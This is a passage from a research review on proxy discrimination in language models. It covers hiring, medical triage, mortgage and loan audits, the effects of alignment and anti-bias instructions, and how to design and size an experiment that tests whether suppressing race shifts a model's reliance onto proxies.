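| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to ignore demographics | Redacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +4.4 | +4.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +1.7 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | +0.5 | −4.2 | 0.0 |
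| Mistral Small 3.2 | −0.5 | +0.8 | −0.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | −1.8 | −1.0 | −0.3 |

For the less consistent models, a difference within about 1.5 points of zero could be chance. The instruction barely changed DeepSeek's disadvantage for women, reduced Gemini's, and produced a clear disadvantage for men in GPT-4.1 nano, which had been nearly balanced. Redaction brings the difference to about zero in every model because it makes the two texts the same.

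With the instruction, flip rates rose from 12.7% to 34.3% in Mistral and from 9.9% to 38.1% in GPT-4.1 nano. Young and Matthews interpret this as greater sensitivity to gender. But most of Mistral's new flips cancelled each other out, so the instruction may just have made its ratings less stable. Young and Matthews measured how often a model changes its answer when the same prompt is repeated, but only for Gemini and only with the ordinary prompt.

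Agreement with hospital staff's ratings fell in four of the five models under the instruction and in all five under redaction. Redaction also removed the patient's age, which is medically relevant. The study doesn't measure displacement either, since it never varies a proxy for gender, such as a medication that mostly women take.

### Mortgage applications from different neighbourhoods

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) audits how a model treats one proxy, the applicant's neighbourhood. The audit used real mortgage applications from 2023 in five US states, all from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. The model received each application twice, once with its real neighbourhood and once with a mostly White neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's income, debts and loan were the same in both versions.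 This produced 8,373 pairs.

Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters decided whether to approve or deny each application and, if they denied it, chose from nine standard reasons. Agarwal and colleagues compared an ordinary prompt with three that added an instruction:

- The law prompt required fair decisions that comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and banned discrimination by race or other protected characteristics.
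- The exclusion prompt said that the neighbourhood's demographics and other characteristics must not influence the decision or the reasons.
- The examiner prompt cast the model as a fair-lending examiner and called any decision influenced by neighbourhood demographics illegal.

With the ordinary prompt, the largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Llama 3.1 in New York. It denied about 55% of applications from mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods, but 34% of the same applications when they came from mostly White ones. The gap was statistically significant in all 15 combinations of state and ethnic group for Llama 3.1, in 13 for a version of Llama trained on finance, in 11 for Qwen2.5 and in 2 for Mistral. The next table gives the average gap in percentage points.

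| Model | Ordinary | Law | Exclusion | Examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 12.0 | 10.3 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama Open Finance | 8.8 | 9.2 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Average of the four | 6.4 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 7.4 |

The exclusion prompt was the only one that lowered the average, and most of the drop came from Llama 3.1, whose gap fell by more than half. It was also the only prompt that told the model directly which details to leave out. The smaller changes in the table mean little because each combination counts equally in a model's average and one has just 44 pairs, so changing four decisions there would move the average by 0.6 points.

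### Changes in the reasons for denial

US lenders must give specific reasons when they deny credit, so that applicants know what to fix or dispute. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared the reasons a model gave when it denied both versions in a pair. The table shows in how many of the 15 combinations applications from minority neighbourhoods got significantly more reasons, or got "Other" as a reason significantly more often.

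| Model and measure | Ordinary | Law | Exclusion | Examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, more reasons | 14 | 12 | 8 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1, "Other" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama Open Finance, more reasons | 13 | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| Llama Open Finance, "Other" | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5, more reasons | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5, "Other" | 8 | 15 | 9 | 14 |
| Mistral, more reasons | 12 | 12 | 3 | 8 |
| Mistral, "Other" | 11 | 13 | 6 | 7 |

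Mistral's decisions looked almost even-handed, so an audit of approval rates alone would have missed the disparity in its reasons for denial. With the ordinary prompt, it cited "Other" for 51.3% of denied applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, compared with 7.7% of those from mostly White neighbourhoods.

Qwen's reasons for denial became vaguer under the law and examiner prompts. Applications from minority neighbourhoods now got fewer reasons than their White counterparts in 8 combinations under the law prompt and 9 under the examiner prompt, but got "Other" more often in nearly all of them. For Black neighbourhoods in Illinois under the law prompt, "Other" appeared in 68.1% of denials, compared with 41.7% for the White versions. Across the four models, the number of combinations with a disparity in "Other" rose from 20 with the ordinary prompt to 35 with the law prompt and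 29 with the examiner prompt, but fell to 15 with the exclusion prompt.

Llama 3.1 changed its reasons in a different way. With the ordinary prompt, it cited collateral more often for minority neighbourhoods in 13 combinations, although the ratio of loan to property value was the same in both versions. That disparity disappeared under the exclusion prompt, but the model cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods in 10 combinations, although the applications contained no credit history. The credit history disparity also appeared in 8 combinations under the law prompt and 7 under the examiner prompt.

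Without added instructions, the finance model cited credit history and insufficient cash more often for minority neighbourhoods. The disparity in citing insufficient cash nearly disappeared under all three added instructions, but the disparity in citing credit history remained under the law and exclusion prompts. Under the law prompt, a new disparity in citing "unverifiable information" appeared in 7 combinations. Some of these changes may reflect a different set of applications, because each prompt changes which pairs a model denies twice.

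### How far the mortgage results reach

The audit probably exaggerates how much these models would respond to a neighbourhood in ordinary lending. The prompt stated the neighbourhood's minority share as a percentage, a much more direct racial signal than a postcode. It left out credit scores and savings, so the models had little other information to use. A real lender had also denied every application in the sample, so most were weak or borderline. Bowen and colleagues found larger racial gaps among such cases. The approval gap was 13.3 points for applicants with low credit scores, compared with 8.5 on average.

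The results may also understate what instructions can do. Agarwal and colleagues sent all prompts in one fixed chat format, which wasn't the one Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen were trained on. This could have weakened the added instructions in particular, because they were in the system message. The models are also much smaller than those a large lender would probably use.

The audit comes closer than the other studies to testing displacement because it measures a proxy's effect with and without an instruction. Qwen's gap between neighbourhoods grew by 2.7 points when the prompt banned racial discrimination, so an instruction meant to prevent bias can increase a proxy's effect. But the prompt never gave the applicant's race, so the model can't have switched from using race to using the neighbourhood. To test for such a switch, researchers would have to state the applicant's race both with and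 without the instruction.

The exclusion prompt tested something different, an instruction to ignore the proxy itself. Its success with Llama 3.1's decisions suggests that naming a proxy can help, but an employer can name only the proxies it has thought of.

### Newer models

The test of this kind with the most recent models told them to ignore prestige rather than race. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on picking the best of ten papers for a query. It then swapped author, citation and venue details between high- and low-prestige papers, leaving titles and abstracts unchanged. A mild instruction to judge only the technical contribution increased the share of recommendations that changed after the swap. The increase was 3.9 percentage points across GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude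 Sonnet 4.6 combined. A stronger instruction to ignore all prestige signals reduced that share in all eight models.

The wording of the two instructions suggests that the mild one may have led models to rely more on the venue. It listed author fame, institution, citation counts and the h-index (a measure of an author's citation record) as details to disregard, but not the venue, which had the strongest influence in a pilot with three smaller models. Jinadu and colleagues changed all the details together, so they can't tell whether this happened. The increase is also small enough that ordinary variation between runs might account for some of it.

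The instructions changed the models' justifications more than their recommendations. Across all eight models, the strong instruction cut mentions of prestige in the justifications from 31.6% to 7.6%, while the share of changed recommendations fell only from 44.2% to 31.4%. An employer who checked a screening model's explanations for mentions of race could likewise overestimate how well an instruction to ignore it had worked.

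Some recent models may have little racial or gender bias for an instruction to remove, at least in simple tests. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), a hiring audit that included Claude Sonnet 5, found no significant difference between Black and White applicants in any model after correcting for multiple tests. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found no detectable disadvantage for minority or female patients in models' pain assessments when the prompt stated race and sex. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, most models released in 2026 had gender gaps of less than one percentage point. None of these results comes from a prompt that told the model to ignore race or sex.

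A model that shows no gap between groups can still react to an instruction to ignore an attribute, as GPT-4.1 nano did in the triage test. Karvonen and Marks found that gaps can reappear in more realistic hiring tasks, where anti-bias instructions often failed. An employer therefore needs to test an instruction on its own job applications, comparing the model's decisions and the gap between groups with its results on redacted copies.

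## What alignment training does to the use of race, sex and disability

An instruction to ignore race affects only the prompt that contains it, while alignment training changes the model itself. Researchers can measure this change by comparing a pre-trained model with its aligned version. Two such comparisons seem to conflict. Sun and colleagues found that alignment makes a model less likely to register race, while Wang, Shen and Thaler found that it increases the weight of race in hiring decisions.

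### Word associations before and after alignment

Sun and colleagues wrote 9,232 prompts in matched pairs. The indirect prompt in each pair lists two words, such as "wallet" and "revolver", and tells the model to write "black" next to one and "white" next to the other. The direct prompt asks how much the model agrees that "black" is more related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". Other pairs use words for guilt and innocence, or pleasant and unpleasant adjectives.

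In the comparison described earlier, alignment made Llama 3 70B agree with the direct statements much less often but raised its share of stereotyped choices on the indirect prompts to 91.4%. The aligned model apparently took the words "black" and "white" on their own to mean colours. Its share of stereotyped choices was almost the same, 93.6%, when the prompt told it to consider the words purely as colours, but much lower when the prompt used names such as DeShawn and Jake.

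Some of the 91.4% may therefore have little to do with people, since English has long linked the colour black with bad things. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever a reader could plausibly take it as racial. That standard is sensible for judging what a model writes, but it makes the result weak evidence of how the model would treat a Black applicant.

To see how a model interprets the words internally, Sun and colleagues used a method called activation patching on the smaller Llama 3 8B:

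1. They ask the model whether a placeholder word refers to race or colour, and record the probability of each answer.
2. They run the model on a word-association prompt and copy its activations at "black" and "white".
3. They put the copied activations in place of the placeholder's and record how much each probability changes.

Their "race-blind score" is the change for colour minus the change for race, averaged over the model's layers:

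$$r_{\text{blind}} = \Delta P_{\text{colour}} - \Delta P_{\text{race}}$$

A positive score means that the model represents the words more as colours, and a negative one more as races.

| Words in the association prompt | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | −0.022 | +0.188 |
| The same words, described as colours | −0.022 | +0.189 |
| Names that signal race | −0.038 | −0.345 |

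In a separate test, the 70B models described their own activations in plain language. The aligned model mentioned race 74.4% less often than the base model on the indirect prompts.

The researchers suspect that safeguards against biased answers stay inactive when a model doesn't represent race internally. They tested this on the aligned 8B model, which originally made the stereotyped choice 97.3% of the time. To strengthen the concept of race, they took activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them as the model processed the association prompts. This lowered the rate to 71.2%. Inserting the activations in early layers worked best, while doing so after layer 18 of 32 had little or no effect.

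Training the model on 431 examples that treat "black" and "white" as races lowered the rate much further, to about 42%. But the example answers also discuss unequal treatment, and one says that White and Black employees often experience workplace policies differently because of disparities and bias. The training may therefore have taught the model to look out for bias as well as to recognise race. When the training changed only the first 20 layers, agreement with the direct statements also fell, from 61.1% to 11.5%, even though the model was already fairly likely to recognise race in those prompts. Inserting activations is the cleaner test, and it left the rate far above the 50% that random pairing would give.

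Another weakness is that Sun and colleagues looked for the effect of inactive safeguards in a model whose safeguards were weak to begin with. The 8B model, unlike the 70B one, still agreed with most of the direct statements (61.1%) after alignment. They also didn't locate a safeguard inside the model or observe one switching on. Their experiments show that representing the words as races reduces stereotyped pairings, but the reason remains a hypothesis.

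### Do word associations predict decisions?

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that such associations affect decisions. The researchers gave eight aligned models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, similar word tests for 21 stereotypes about race, sex, religion and health, and paired each test with a decision. For example, a model wrote short profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, then recommended one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. GPT-4 tended to recommend the White candidate for the executive job. Across the models, 19 of the 21 stereotypes affected decisions, though less strongly than they affected word associations.

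Bai and colleagues then had GPT-4 do a word test and the matching decision in one prompt. They scored associations from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias. Each one-point rise in the score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7, which would take an even chance to 73%. This probably overstates how well associations predict decisions in general, because GPT-4 could see its word-test answers when it made the decision and may have stayed consistent with them. The decisions also closely resembled the word tests. In one, the model had to say which of two preschoolers, one Black and one White, should draw "painful" and which "joyful". Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this resemblance limits how well the result applies to realistic decisions.

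GPT-4 was also less biased when it assessed one person at a time. It answered yes 91% of the time when asked whether a female student should study science. Associations may therefore matter more when a model assigns people to different jobs than when it decides whether to interview each applicant. An audit of callbacks could miss this bias, because a model can favour Black applicants for interviews and still steer them towards clerical work.

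In some models, word associations also depend on whether the model reasons before it answers. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated 15 of the word tests on newer models. Turning on reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.59 to 0.18. The average was 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.13 for OpenAI's reasoning model o3, but these are different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. Reasoning made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3.

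The reduction was largest in the test linking race with guilt. There was none in the skin-tone test, which used words such as "dark" and "light". Apsel and Jones suggest that these words have too many other meanings, which fits the idea that safeguards fail on ambiguous text. But the guilt test used "Black" and "White", which are also ambiguous, so reasoning can apparently overcome some of the ambiguity that Sun and colleagues studied.

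### Stated attributes in hiring decisions

Wang, Shen and Thaler tested how alignment affects hiring decisions. They built résumés from US labour-market data for 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment, and added a block to each résumé stating the candidate's sex, race and disability status. Each of the 29 models chose 70,800 times between two candidates with different qualifications. The researchers then used regressions to separate the effect of each attribute from the effects of the qualifications.

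All 20 aligned models favoured women, and 18 favoured Black candidates. On average, they selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In field experiments, human employers have given 32% fewer positive responses to Black applicants, 41% fewer to disabled applicants, and slightly more to women.

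Ten matched pairs of models show what alignment contributed. The table gives each characteristic's effect on the log odds that a model picks the candidate.

| Characteristic | Before alignment | After alignment | Increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +0.026 | +0.126 | 396% |
| Black | +0.019 | +0.096 | 413% |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 152% |
| One more year of education | +0.021 | +0.097 | 352% |
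| One more year of work experience | +0.094 | +0.399 | 326% |

An effect of 0.126 means that a woman beats an otherwise identical man about 53% of the time, up from 50.6% before alignment.

The percentages are so large partly because the pre-trained models chose almost at random. They barely responded to qualifications either, and alignment increased the effect of nearly everything on the résumé. The effects of the attributes changed much less relative to that of education. Being female was worth about 1.2 years of education before alignment and 1.3 after it, and being Black was worth 0.9 years before and 1.0 after. The disability penalty fell from 1.6 years of education to 0.9. So alignment worsened disabled candidates' chances in absolute terms but reduced the weight of disability relative to qualifications. The absolute effect matters more to applicants, but the relative one suggests that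 much of the change came from models learning to respond to résumés at all, and only part from a new preference between groups.

Wang, Shen and Thaler think disability fares worst because alignment data cover it less. They examined the 110,295 safety-related training examples for Olmo 3, a model whose training data are all public. Disability appeared in 4.6% of them, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. Examples containing arguments for a group's equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence covers only three groups and one dataset, and nobody has retrained the model with more examples about disability to see whether the penalty shrinks.

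A second comparison of models before and after alignment gives weaker results for race. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten model families from different developers, using names instead of stated attributes to indicate race and sex. Alignment raised callbacks by about 1.5 percentage points for Black applicants and 1.1 points for women. The shifts that Wang, Shen and Thaler found amount to roughly 1.9 and 2.5 points on the same scale.

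However, the result for race came almost entirely from Gemma 3 and Granite 4. Without them, the average shift was close to zero. Before alignment, these two models called back Black applicants about 7 points less often than White ones. Afterwards they treated the two groups almost equally, so alignment removed a bias against Black applicants and added little or no preference for them. The result for women was more robust, though leaving out one model halved it.

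Bone and colleagues also found that qualifications explained 9.3% of the variation in callbacks before alignment and 16.5% after it, while the share explained by race, sex and age rose only from 1.5% to 1.6%. This supports the view that alignment mostly makes models more responsive to qualifications.

### The reversal between model generations

Gao and colleagues offer less direct evidence about alignment, because they compared finished models released at different times. Only GPT-3.5-turbo, their oldest model, favoured White-sounding names. It answered yes for only the White-sounding name in 953 pairs of profiles, and for only the Black-sounding name in 443. It also favoured men, by 1.92 percentage points, while ten of the twelve later models with results for sex favoured women.

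Alignment training in itself can't explain the reversal, because GPT-3.5-turbo had already been trained with human feedback. A change in what developers rewarded during that training could explain it, but other differences between the models could also have contributed. For example, GPT-3.5-turbo answered yes for 91% of applicants, while most of the later models answered yes for about half.

The results for OpenAI's models fit Gao and colleagues' suggestion that alignment methods have matured. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, favoured Black-sounding names by only 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4 mini, from 2026, had no significant gap. But three of the four models from 2026 still favoured Black-sounding names, and GLM-5.1, the newest, did so by 1.60 points. Model size may also matter, since Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in favour of Black-sounding names, while the much larger Llama 3.3 70B had no significant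 gap.

Results from other recent audits are also mixed. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports that models tended to choose women over men and Black candidates over White ones, though GPT-5 and some others were more balanced. In the hiring task in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), hiring rates didn't differ significantly by race or sex. An employer therefore can't assume that an aligned model favors a particular group, or any group at all.

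### When work experience is missing

Agan and Starr found that employers relied more on race when they couldn't see criminal records. The closest parallel in a study of alignment is a test by Wang, Shen and Thaler. About a fifth of the candidates in that test had no work experience, so their résumés had no work section. Résumés showed general skills in the descriptions of past jobs, so the model had no information about these candidates' general skills either.

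In the matched pairs, alignment added a penalty for candidates with no experience of 0.067 in log odds if they were female, 0.054 if they were Black and 0.072 if they were disabled. These penalties are in addition to the general disadvantage of having no experience. The table lists them with the other effects of alignment and shows how each group ends up relative to otherwise identical candidates.

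| | Alignment's effect, with experience | Extra effect when experience is missing | Position after alignment, with experience | Position after alignment, without experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +0.124 | −0.067 | +0.149 | +0.080 |
| Black | +0.097 | −0.054 | +0.116 | +0.063 |
| Disabled | −0.055 | −0.072 | −0.089 | −0.173 |

Among candidates without experience, women and Black candidates had only about half their usual advantage over men and White candidates, and the penalty for disabled candidates nearly doubled. In a choice between two otherwise identical candidates, a Black candidate's chance of selection fell from 52.9% to 51.6%. The effect of race moved in the direction that the economists' theory predicts, but it did not become a disadvantage.

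Averaged over all candidates, the penalties were small because most candidates had experience. Wang, Shen and Thaler calculate that they were between 0.011 and 0.015 for each group. Alignment also made models reward qualifications more when a candidate belonged to one of these groups. This added 0.140 for the average woman, 0.061 for the average Black candidate and 0.037 for the average disabled candidate.

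The result for race is the least certain. Across all 20 aligned models, the extra penalty for Black candidates without experience was 0.019, which was not statistically significant. The corresponding penalties for women and disabled candidates were 0.040 and 0.050, and both were clearly significant.

The penalties could reflect guesses based on the group, as in the economists' theory, or the loss of a bonus. Alignment gave women a bonus of about 0.021 for each year of experience. Over three years that adds up to 0.063, almost exactly the penalty for missing experience. The bonus for Black candidates was smaller and would take five or six years to match their penalty of 0.054. Disabled candidates got no such bonus, so their penalty is better evidence of a negative guess, although they too lost a bonus for general skills. This comparison is only approximate because the bonuses and penalties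 come from separate regressions.

The test also differs from ban-the-box laws, under which an employer knows that the form leaves out criminal history and the applicant may well have a clean record. In this test, the candidates actually had no experience, so the gap in the résumé was itself evidence against them. A closer match would use experienced candidates and withhold their work history.

### When the model gets more information

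If models use race to guess about individuals, giving them more information should narrow racial gaps. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) tested this with loan applications. Five aligned models from 2024 proposed interest rates for 197 simulated applicants. A short prompt gave only the applicant's credit score and race. A longer one added income, the size of the loan, and its ratio to the value of the property, among other details. A second version of the test named the applicant's university instead of their race, using Howard University to signal Black applicants and Brigham Young University, which has very few Black students, to signal White ones.

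The table shows the average absolute difference between the rates for the two versions of an applicant, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

| Model | Race stated, short prompt | Race stated, longer prompt | University, short prompt | University, longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.9 | 6.5 | 42.1 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.7 | 32.4 | 6.1 | 16.2 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 29.2 | 14.0 | 29.3 | 1.3 |
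| Command R | 110.5 | 23.5 | 20.1 | 22.1 |
| Command R+ | 27.8 | 17.6 | 27.1 | 12.2 |

When race was stated, the difference shrank in four of the five models but more than doubled in Llama 3.1 70B. The differences didn't all favour White applicants. Command R charged Black applicants much less on average with the short prompt, but more with the longer one.

Cook and Kazinnik consider the narrowing consistent with statistical discrimination, but the prompts differed in other ways. In the short prompt, "a Black man" or "a white man" walks into a bank to get a loan. The longer one describes a mortgage application in which race is one line among several, so race may have mattered less because it was less prominent. Mistral's rates were also lower for the mortgages, which may have left less room for large differences.

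In another of their experiments, the model played a White or a Black loan officer. The officer's race should make no difference to how likely an applicant is to repay. With the short prompt, Mistral charged Black applicants 31 basis points more than White ones as a White officer, and 37 basis points less as a Black officer. With the longer prompt, it charged Black applicants 14 basis points more as a White officer and 7 more as a Black officer. At least part of the gap with the short prompt must have come from something other than a fixed belief about which group repays its loans.

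Cook and Kazinnik didn't test models before alignment, so their results can't show whether alignment caused any of this.

### How a model can notice race less and use it more

The internal scores from Sun and colleagues largely explain the apparent contradiction. When the prompt contained only "black" and "white", alignment made the model represent race less. When it contained names that signal race, alignment moved the score from −0.038 to −0.345, which means the model represented race much more strongly. The base model represented both meanings of the words, color and race, whatever the prompt, while the aligned model represented the likelier one. Wang, Shen and Thaler stated each candidate's race, so their prompts did not have this ambiguity.

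Alignment can change both how readily a model recognises race and how the model then acts on it. In an invented example, some feature of a résumé lowers a Black candidate's score by 0.05, and the model adds a bonus for Black candidates whenever it recognises their race. Alignment raises the bonus from 0.02 to 0.10 but makes the model less likely to recognise race when the résumé only hints at it.

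| | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus when the model registers race | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Chance of registering race from a hint | 50% | 10% |
| Net effect when race is stated | −0.03 | +0.05 |
| Average net effect when there is only a hint | −0.04 | −0.04 |

Alignment turns a disadvantage into an advantage when race is stated, and otherwise has no effect. The contrast between names and dialect described earlier is similar. In this example, deleting the statement of race from the aligned model's input would lower the candidate's score by 0.09, even though the feature's own penalty is unchanged.

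It is uncertain how clear a signal of race must be to activate a safeguard. Cook and Kazinnik found that the word "Howard" strongly activated a direction associated with race in Mistral, so a historically Black university may be a clear signal rather than a hint. Yet with the short prompt, Mistral's rates still differed by 29.3 basis points between graduates of Howard and BYU. If activating that direction were enough to trigger a safeguard, the gap should have been small. But the two universities also differ in religion, so race may not account for the whole gap.

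### Graduation year as a proxy for age

None of these experiments measured the effect of a college or postcode before and after alignment, but Bone and colleagues did measure the effect of another proxy, graduation year, in this way. They left the applicant's age out of the profiles and varied the graduation year to suggest an age of either 22 to 35 or 45 to 58.

Alignment lowered callbacks for the older applicants by an average of 3.6 percentage points, and they fell in eight of the ten model families. This shift was much more consistent than the one for race, and it is the clearest case in hiring of a proxy that gained influence after alignment. In Granite 4, the age gap went from zero to 10 points.

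The age penalty may not come from displacement, though. Nothing suggests that the models had been using age directly and switched to graduation year when training discouraged this. Alignment also made the models respond more to skills and job titles, so graduation year may have gained weight along with the rest of the profile. In the checkpoints saved during Olmo 3's alignment, the age penalty grew at the stage that most improved the model's ability to choose by qualifications. The older applicants also had the same work history as the younger ones despite having graduated decades earlier, which a model could treat as a sign of a weak career.

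Whatever its cause, the penalty matters more because aligned models agree with one another more often. Bone and colleagues found that the share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten models usually passed over rose from 5.6% before alignment to 17.3% after. Among the aligned models, this share averaged 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger applicants. If one employer's model rejected an older applicant, the next employer's model would therefore often do the same.

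## How to test whether suppression causes proxy discrimination

The test of graduation year did not include the applicants' ages. To test whether a model switches from an attribute to a proxy, a researcher has to state the attribute and measure the proxy's effect, then suppress the attribute and measure the effect again on the same applications. None of the experiments on language models described so far does all of this, although such an experiment would be fairly cheap to run.

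### Crossing suppression with the proxy

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether hiding race makes a model rely more on an applicant's college. The test starts with realistic résumés for one kind of job and varies four things:

- The application states that the applicant is Black or White, and the name matches.
- The applicant attended Howard or a mostly White university with similar admissions standards and graduate earnings.
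- The application includes the applicant's score on a job-related skills test or leaves it out.
- The researcher applies no suppression, redacts the race and name, tells the model to ignore race, or uses a copy of the model trained to ignore it.

This gives 32 combinations, of which 28 are distinct, because redaction makes the Black and White versions of an application identical.

Let $p$ be the share of applications that the model recommends for interview, $A$ and $B$ the two colleges, and $S$ and $0$ the conditions with and without suppression. Then

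$$\text{displacement} = \left(p_A^{S} - p_B^{S}\right) - \left(p_A^{0} - p_B^{0}\right)$$

In an invented example, the interview rates are:

| | College A | College B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 40% | 36% | 4 points |
| With suppression | 38% | 30% | 8 points |

Displacement is 4 points. The subtraction removes any weight the college should get as evidence of training, as long as suppression doesn't change that weight.

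Averaging the effects would hide the result. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) crossed five attributes to make 32 profiles and had 18 models rate each profile ten times. For each attribute, it averaged the effect over all 16 combinations of the other four. This works well for measuring an attribute's overall effect, but in the example above it would give 6 points for the college, which is wrong for both conditions.

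Running the test with and without the skills score helps to explain any displacement. If a model infers race from the college and then ability from race, displacement should be larger when the score is missing. If redaction has instead disabled a safeguard, the score may make little difference. When the score is left out, the prompt should say that the employer doesn't collect scores, because a model might otherwise treat a missing score as a bad sign about the applicant. Wang, Shen and Thaler's test of missing work experience had that problem.

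Training is the hardest form of suppression to test because it also changes many other things about the model. For example, in the regressions by Bone and colleagues, Granite 4's coefficient on one measure of qualifications rose from 0.03 before alignment to 2.83 after it. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of one model on the same data, but give only one copy the examples about ignoring race.

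Even then, the researcher should check whether the model has become more responsive to everything. Suppose the college gap in interview rates grew from 4 points to 8 after training. If the effect of a good skills score also doubled, from 10 points to 20, the larger college gap would be part of a general change. If the effect of the skills score stayed at 10 points, the growth would be specific to the college.

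Redaction and instructions need controls too. Deleting an applicant's phone number shows whether the model reacts to any missing line, and adding an irrelevant instruction of the same length shows whether it reacts to any extra sentence.

### How many résumés the test needs

Displacement is harder to detect than an ordinary gap because it combines the random error of four interview rates. With 1,000 different résumés behind each rate, the standard error is

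$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60 + 0.36 \times 0.64 + 0.38 \times 0.62 + 0.30 \times 0.70}{1000}} \approx 0.030$$

or 3.0 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the estimate of 4 points would run from about −2 to 10. An experiment of this size would detect a true displacement of 4 points only about a quarter of the time.

Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a sample-size formula for tests of language models. Adapted to four rates, it gives

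$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.916}{0.04^2} \approx 4{,}500$$

résumés per cell, where 0.916 is the sum of the four products above. That makes 18,000 applications. Detecting an ordinary gap between 40% and 36% would take about 4,600.

The researcher can cut this number by using the same résumés in all four cells. A strong résumé tends to get an interview in every version and a weak one in none, so calculating the displacement for each résumé and then averaging cancels out most of the variation between résumés. The size of the reduction depends on how strongly the model's decisions correlate across versions of the same résumé.

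| Correlation between versions | Standard error with 1,000 résumés per cell | Résumés needed per cell | Decisions needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (different résumés) | 3.0 points | 4,500 | 18,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 points | 2,250 | 9,000 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 points | 1,350 | 5,400 |

Even the most expensive version is feasible. Gao and colleagues built 24,024 pairs of profiles, or 48,048 applications, for their test of race.

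Some of the remaining error comes from randomness in the model's answers. Miller recommends using the model's probability of saying yes instead of a single answer, or averaging several answers if the model reasons before answering. In an example where the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, using them cuts the variance by two-thirds. Setting the model to always give its most likely answer would not help in that example, because it turns a 51% chance of yes into a certain yes and a 49% chance into a certain no.

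A model will tend to treat ten rewordings of one résumé alike, so they provide less evidence than ten different résumés. Miller found that accounting for such clusters tripled the standard error on one reading test. The number of base résumés or job advertisements therefore matters more than the number of variants. Gao and colleagues' pairs came from 6,006 job postings, while *The Audit Decides the Verdict* used only 12 base profiles for hiring.

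*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired method to more than two conditions, so one analysis can cover every form of suppression. But testing three forms gives three chances of a false alarm. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this across all comparisons. With a strict correction for three tests, the example needs about 6,000 independent résumés per cell instead of 4,500.

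Establishing a null result requires a separate sample-size calculation. If the true displacement is zero, ruling out a displacement of 4 points in either direction takes about 4,900 independent résumés per cell, and ruling out 2 points takes about 20,000. The researcher should choose the smallest displacement that matters before seeing the data.

Planting a known bias also helps test whether the analysis can detect it. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* did this with rankings of emergency patients. It estimated a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48, but its estimate for a planted difference of 0.10 was indistinguishable from zero.

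### Sharma's test of how much a feature reveals

Before running such an experiment, a researcher has to decide which features could serve as proxies. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test of "proxy capacity", meaning how well a feature reveals that someone belongs to a group. The test finds the value of the feature at which the group's share is highest, such as the postcode with the largest share of Black residents. It flags the feature if that share reaches a threshold:

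$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1 - \pi + B\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the group's share of the whole population. $B$ is the strength of evidence required: how many times more common the value must be among group members than among other people.

If the group makes up 20% of the population and $B$ is 19, the threshold is 3.8 / 4.6, or 82.6%. The test flags postcodes as a proxy if members of the group make up at least 82.6% of some postcode. For a group that makes up half the population, the threshold is 95%. Sharma adjusts the threshold for group size because a fixed one would be much harder to reach for small groups. For a group that makes up 3% of the population, reaching a fixed threshold of 95% would require a $B$ of 614.

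The test looks for the most revealing value, so it can catch proxies that an average would miss. Most colleges reveal little about an applicant's race, so the average association between college and race may be weak even though Howard is a strong clue. Sharma found a similar problem in a well-known census dataset. A common measure of average association linked being Asian or Pacific Islander more closely to birth in the United States than to birth in China, India or Vietnam. Sharma's test flagged those three countries. It also flagged "husband" as a proxy for being male and "wife" for being female.

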